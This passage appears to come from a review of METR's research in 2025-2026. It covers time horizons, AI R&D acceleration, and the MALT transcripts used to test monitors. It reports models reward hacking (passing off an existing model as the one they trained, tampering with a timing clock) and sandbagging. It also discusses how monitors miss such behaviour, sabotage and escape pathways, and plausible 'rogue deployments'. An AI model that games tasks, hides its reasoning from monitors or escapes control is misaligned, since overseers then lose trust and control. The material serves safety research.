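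These results have the same weakness as Opus 4.5's. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. Most of the difference came from the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere, so the improvement may well be real. Even so, a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the lower end would imply a doubling time of nearly six months. Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

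By the autumn of 2026, METR was using other evidence to judge the pace of progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, progress sped up further after a period when time horizons already seemed to be growing unusually quickly.

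*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The index doesn't measure human working time, so one can't simply halve METR's doubling times to match.

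METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the twofold figure and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves without human researchers) less than a year away. That is a lot to infer from a change in pace that might be close to zero under some analyses. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

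METR found a smaller acceleration when it included models from all developers, with the rate since October 2025 at 1.4 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

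## What else did METR publish in the quarter?

METR also released a dataset for testing whether automated monitors catch models that cheat, reviewed safety work by OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared twelve companies' safety policies. It was repeating its trial of whether AI makes programmers faster. One of its researchers co-wrote a paper on how slower growth in computing power would affect time horizons.

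### Can a monitor catch cheating and sandbagging?

METR uses language models to monitor its test runs, but it had no large set of runs with known answers to check those monitors against. On 14 October, METR (2025) released such a set, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models attempting 403 tasks, mostly from HCAST and RE-Bench. METR published the 7,179 transcripts whose tasks were already public and withheld the rest, partly so that companies wouldn't train on them.

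Only 103 of the transcripts show unprompted reward hacking. In one, the model was supposed to speed up a training script but instead passed off an existing model as the one it had trained. METR also looked for spontaneous sandbagging and found no clear case. The closest were 32 runs in which a model gave up with plenty of resources left, which can have innocent causes. METR therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways, which produced 1,505 more transcripts. Claude often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit the mentions out.

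For comparison, reviewers confirmed that 1,014 runs were harmless. Another 8,229 are only presumed harmless, and METR expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. That is more than all the unprompted examples it confirmed, but METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed runs.

Each monitor reads a transcript in pieces and scores it from 0 to 10. The best monitor ranks a random reward-hacking run above a random harmless run about 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the figure is 91%. METR estimates that its staff have time to deal with false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The monitor METR used on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a month later raised false alarms on about 3.5% of the honest runs.

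The sandbagging result deserves less trust, because Claude had been told to sandbag and often did so obviously. Monitors were also worse at detecting sandbagging when they couldn't see the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. But a model that quietly imitated a weaker one might leave no trace in a transcript. Monitors sometimes missed even blatant cheating. One built on OpenAI's o4-mini gave a score of 0 to a run in which the agent had tampered with the clock that timed its program.

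The UK AI Security Institute has used MALT to compare monitors, according to METR's progress report for September to November. METR's *Notes* page also lists early results, dated 6 October, on whether monitors can detect a model secretly working on a second task. Monitors detected harder second tasks more easily.

### Reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety work

In late October METR published two reviews of a company's evidence and reasoning, rather than testing the model itself. The first, by METR (2025), came out on 23 October and covered gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August for anyone to download. OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or add safeguards later, and a malicious user can retrain it. So before the release, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking, to see whether it would reach "High" capability. OpenAI's safety policy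 says a model at that level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model did not reach it.

METR's task was to suggest improvements to this experiment that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so OpenAI's verdict could depend heavily on that test.

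OpenAI fixed faults in ProtocolQA, reran it, and added training data that resembled it more closely. It also stated its assumptions about an attacker's resources and reported how often the model failed because it refused to answer. It carried out two of METR's six requests for further tests and did not adopt the one safeguard METR proposed.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. The difference is apparently METR's request for clear criteria for High capability, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. The criteria matter because the results were mixed. The model scored above the human average on a virology test but below experts on two tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and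 outsiders can't see how OpenAI weighed these results against each other.

The model card covers recommendations from all the outside reviewers, and gives reasons for declining three that reviewers had marked urgent:

- OpenAI did not extend to every test a method that gives the model several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little gain.
- It kept ProtocolQA in its criteria despite the test's imperfect coverage, because removing it would have left a major gap.
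- It did not calculate how much the open model could help where closed models refuse, because its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks in these tests.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. In discussing the criteria for High capability, METR's draft compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier version. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but the removed comparison concerned the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met.

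The second review dealt with a broader argument, that misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's models poses an acceptable risk. Anthropic's safety policy will eventually require the company to make this case, and in 2025 it wrote a practice version, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judge that there is a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examines nine ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or escaping the company's control.

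METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published with it on 28 October, agrees that the risk was low, both for Opus 4 and for the later Opus 4.1. METR also accepted that each of the nine pathways added little risk. It was less convinced by some of the general claims behind the argument:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | METR's view |
|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work | Agrees |
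| It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Mostly agrees |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable across interactions | Mostly agrees |

Anthropic argued that a model with a hidden motive would need to plan its deception in writing, where monitors could see it. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal may not take any planning, because training could make it something like an instinct. A model might learn to recognise tests in the same way, in which case its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. It wrote that current systems could conceivably do this if no precautions were taken.

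METR still considered such hidden misalignment unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities were limited. The second reason becomes weaker as models improve. METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to put an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks of tens or hundreds of hours, and that it keep better records of incidents.

From 20 August, METR could read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples from its alignment tests and evidence that Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR judged the redactions in the public version reasonable, and Anthropic made no changes to METR's text. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It had also hoped to interview several employees who hadn't seen the company's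 answers to its checklist of assumptions, but interviewed only one before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

In one of those checklist answers, Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for reasoning about misbehaviour may stop writing down such reasoning without behaving any better. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Bowman and colleagues say that the exercise also led to changes in training meant to keep models' reasoning faithful and easy to monitor.

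Three weeks later, METR reached a conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that relied on similar checklist answers from OpenAI, which METR had not verified. The Anthropic case suggests that a company can get such an answer wrong without meaning to mislead anyone.

Bowman and colleagues largely agree with METR's review but do not endorse every concern, and think more time would have settled some of the disagreements. METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, all listed on its *Updates* page.

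### What do companies' safety policies have in common?

On 9 December METR updated its comparison of the policies in which AI companies set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies and nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | – |
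| Internal or external oversight | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | – |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
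| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements. The table records only whether a policy includes an element, so a vague promise counts as much as a precise one. Other elements depend on the one that is most often missing, since a capability threshold offers little protection if the company's tests underestimate the model's capabilities.

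The most common threats in the policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two dangers, automated AI research and autonomous replication. Six policies cover automated AI research. Only Magic's lists autonomous replication by name, though Naver's and xAI's include loss of control more generally.

The December version also compares the policies with new regulation, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which had been voluntary.

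### From single models to whole companies

In its progress report for September to November, METR announced that it would start assessing AI companies as a whole instead of one model at a time. It planned to combine capability tests, forecasts, evidence of real-world effects and information from the companies into regular public assessments of the risk that the industry loses control of its AI systems.

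The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas OpenAI had that right for its two reviews in late 2025. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

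METR added the longer tasks it was building that autumn to the expanded task suite, but in its next progress report, for December to February, it described that suite as already nearly saturated.

In another project, METR studied how far success on benchmarks carries over to real work. In March 2026, it published results for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI agents' solutions that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

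### Does AI make programmers faster?

METR was also repeating its best-known study of real work. In the first trial, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) decided at random whether they could use AI on each. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

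The repeat began in August 2025. By the autumn progress report, it had about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks, and it eventually reached 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

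METR nevertheless decided to redesign the study, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. The study was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers now ran AI agents in the background while doing other work, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

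The missing people and tasks probably make AI look less useful than it was, and METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change, and both intervals include zero effect. METR makes a stronger claim in its progress report for that winter, where it writes that the data suggest "material acceleration".

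METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Assigning developers this way would stop them from choosing tasks according to whether AI would help, but would probably deter even more of those who depend on AI. Questionnaires are easier to run, but developers in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points.

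### What if computing power grows more slowly?

Time horizons grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and so did the computing power that companies spent on AI research and training. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how time horizons would change if growth in computing power slowed. Joel Becker is the METR researcher among the three.

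In their model, more computing power lengthens time horizons in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. If computing power for training and experiments grows at the same rate, the long-run result is

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(1+r)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

Each $g$ is a growth rate. The term $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, rises by 1%. The term $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when computing power for experiments rises by 1%. Both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so $\varepsilon(1+r)$ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

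To check whether $\varepsilon$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose almost linearly with training compute, though the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call this limited evidence, and estimated many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

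They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% time horizon of the same length would arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicts. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

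The 50% forecast already looks too late. If Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and time horizons double every seven months, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, by spring 2028, around when the projected slowdown begins.

The model also assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits the improvement of algorithms. This rules out AI systems speeding up AI research enough for progress to accelerate sharply without more computing power. That assumption became harder to defend in autumn 2026, when METR assessed Anthropic and attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI's own research.
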